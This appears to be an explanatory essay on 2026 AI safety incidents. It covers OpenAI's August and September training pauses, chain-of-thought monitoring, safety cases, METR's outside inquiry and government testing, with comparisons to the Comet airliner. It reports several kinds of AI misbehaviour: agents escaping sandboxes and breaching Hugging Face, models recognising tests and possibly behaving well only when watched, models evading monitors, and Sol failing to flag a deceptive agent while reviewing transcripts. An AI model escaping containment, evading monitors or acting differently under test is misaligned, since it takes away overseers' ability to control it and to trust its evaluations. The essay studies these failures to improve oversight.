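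Models are getting better at recognising tests. In November 2026 Girit, Hariharan and Shor, working with METR, used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. According to the newsletter Transformer, mentions of being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its own results less informative.

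A model that can recognise a test could behave well only when it is being tested, although recognition does not prove that its behaviour changes. A model that can tell an alignment test from a capability test may also be unable to tell a test from real use. Recognising a test could also lead to worse behaviour. The Hugging Face agents recognised that they were in a test, and their mistaken ideas about the scoring made their behaviour worse. Preloading made the Comet's cabin last longer in testing, so once engineers understood the effect, they knew that the test had overestimated the cabin's life. With test recognition, researchers may not know whether the results make a model's behaviour look better or worse than it would be in real use.

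### Monitoring and the August pause

OpenAI shut down the internal model and restricted access to it. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

The new rules relied heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. OpenAI had already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not the ExploitGym tests. It calculated that its current monitors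 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate may be somewhat favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight when it reviewed the incident. The method also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning honestly. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors when told to try, though it suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Transformer notes that Astra relied less on written reasoning, a change that came months earlier than in the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitoring of this kind "has no good substitute now".

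OpenAI therefore built much of its response to one model's failure on a method that became less reliable with its next model. This kind of problem is to be expected if the first two premises are both true. But somebody had foreseen this one and OpenAI had measured it, so the company had a chance to prepare.

Adding other safeguards may not help much if the same conditions defeat them all. Dung and Mai (2026) compare seven alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* and tentatively conclude that many share weaknesses. They list sudden capability jumps among the conditions that could defeat several methods at once.

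In July, OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors or the safeguards in its public products to the ExploitGym tests, so the agents had little to get past except the sandbox. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the test. The company had left them out to measure the models' full abilities. Aircraft engineers face a similar conflict when they test a structure until it breaks, but the damage stays inside the test building.

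Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The assurance was weak because the company was disclosing break-ins by its own models during the same weeks.

### The September pause

The August changes did not prevent another escape. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, a model reached the internet from its sandbox. OpenAI responded on 20 September by halting all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. It resumed on 1 October.

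This time OpenAI addressed the known faults and also changed the conditions its models run in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without a live internet connection, in sandboxes that the company's strongest models continually try to break. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

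A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI could not simply unplug the internet. Disconnecting the computers has the same advantage as the thicker skin of the later Comets, which lowered the stress everywhere, so engineers did not need to know where the next crack would start. Without a connection, OpenAI does not need to predict which route an agent would use to reach the internet. But this protects only training. Customers want agents that can use the internet, so a model must eventually work under conditions that its training did not include.

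The two pauses differed from the grounding of the Comet in several ways:

| | Comet | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | BOAC, then the minister, who withdrew the British certificates | the company |
| Length | ten weeks after Elba; about four years after Naples | two weeks in August; 11 days in September |
| Outside inquiry | a judge and three expert assessors, in public | three researchers, six days on site, seven agreed questions |
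| New rules | compulsory tests of complete, unused cabins from July 1956 | guidelines that the company wrote for itself |

The shorter pauses alone do not prove that OpenAI was careless. Engineers can change software much faster than they can build a new cabin, and agents can test a repaired sandbox continuously. But after Elba, BOAC also believed that it had done everything possible in the time it took. The length of the pauses matters less than whether OpenAI knew why the model had escaped and had good evidence that it could not escape again.

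### Safety cases

OpenAI proposes to provide that evidence through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during the second pause, argues that developers should have to produce this kind of safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", and so largely accepts the first premise on this point.

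*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for training AI safely. They require a safety case that covers the model's training, the sandbox and the monitoring. Another team member then looks for gaps, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report. Each senior leader who reviews the documents can veto the run. If staff find a new problem that undermines the safety case, such as a security weakness, they must be ready to pause all the affected runs.

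A written dissent might have helped the Abell Committee, which never asked whether fatigue could burst the cabin. It would help less against a danger nobody on the team can imagine. In addition, the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines give an internal oversight body access to the safety case and allow auditors enough access to check its claims.

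METR has tried something similar on a smaller scale. One of its monitors blocks an agent's dangerous actions one at a time. In September 2026, Haskins and colleagues listed the claims that would have to be true for this monitor to work, along with the evidence for each claim and the gaps that remained. Such a list makes it easier for other people to find a weak assumption. It would have made De Havilland's belief that a cabin able to hold 2P would not fail from fatigue easier to notice, though the experts of the time might still have agreed with it.

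### Outside investigations and government testing

METR's inquiry was much narrower than the one Lord Cohen led. OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack, whereas Hall's staff at Farnborough had been able to test another Comet and see how its cabin failed.

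The three investigators also had more evidence than they could read, about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

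Some readers of the report objected to calling the inquiry independent, since METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. One asked for the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has when it investigates American air accidents. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again had affected some of its decisions about the text, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data, so the restrictions became looser in practice.

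According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants all AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with outside researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major companies. Routine records would help show how often new models fail in new ways. Famous incidents can't show this because they are a biased sample, like a list of collapsed bridges.

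Governments have begun to test models before release, but the arrangements are unsettled. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. In October, Lawfare, an American legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release and to set safety and security requirements.

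Competition makes it harder for one developer to stop for long. OpenAI described its pause as costly for this reason, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed that all developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring was the safeguard that Astra had weakened.

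The thresholds would rely partly on measures of how well a model predicts text, so using them would also require evidence that those measures track dangerous abilities. The British rule of 1956 on cabin tests was far more specific than this proposal, which does not specify where the first threshold would lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.
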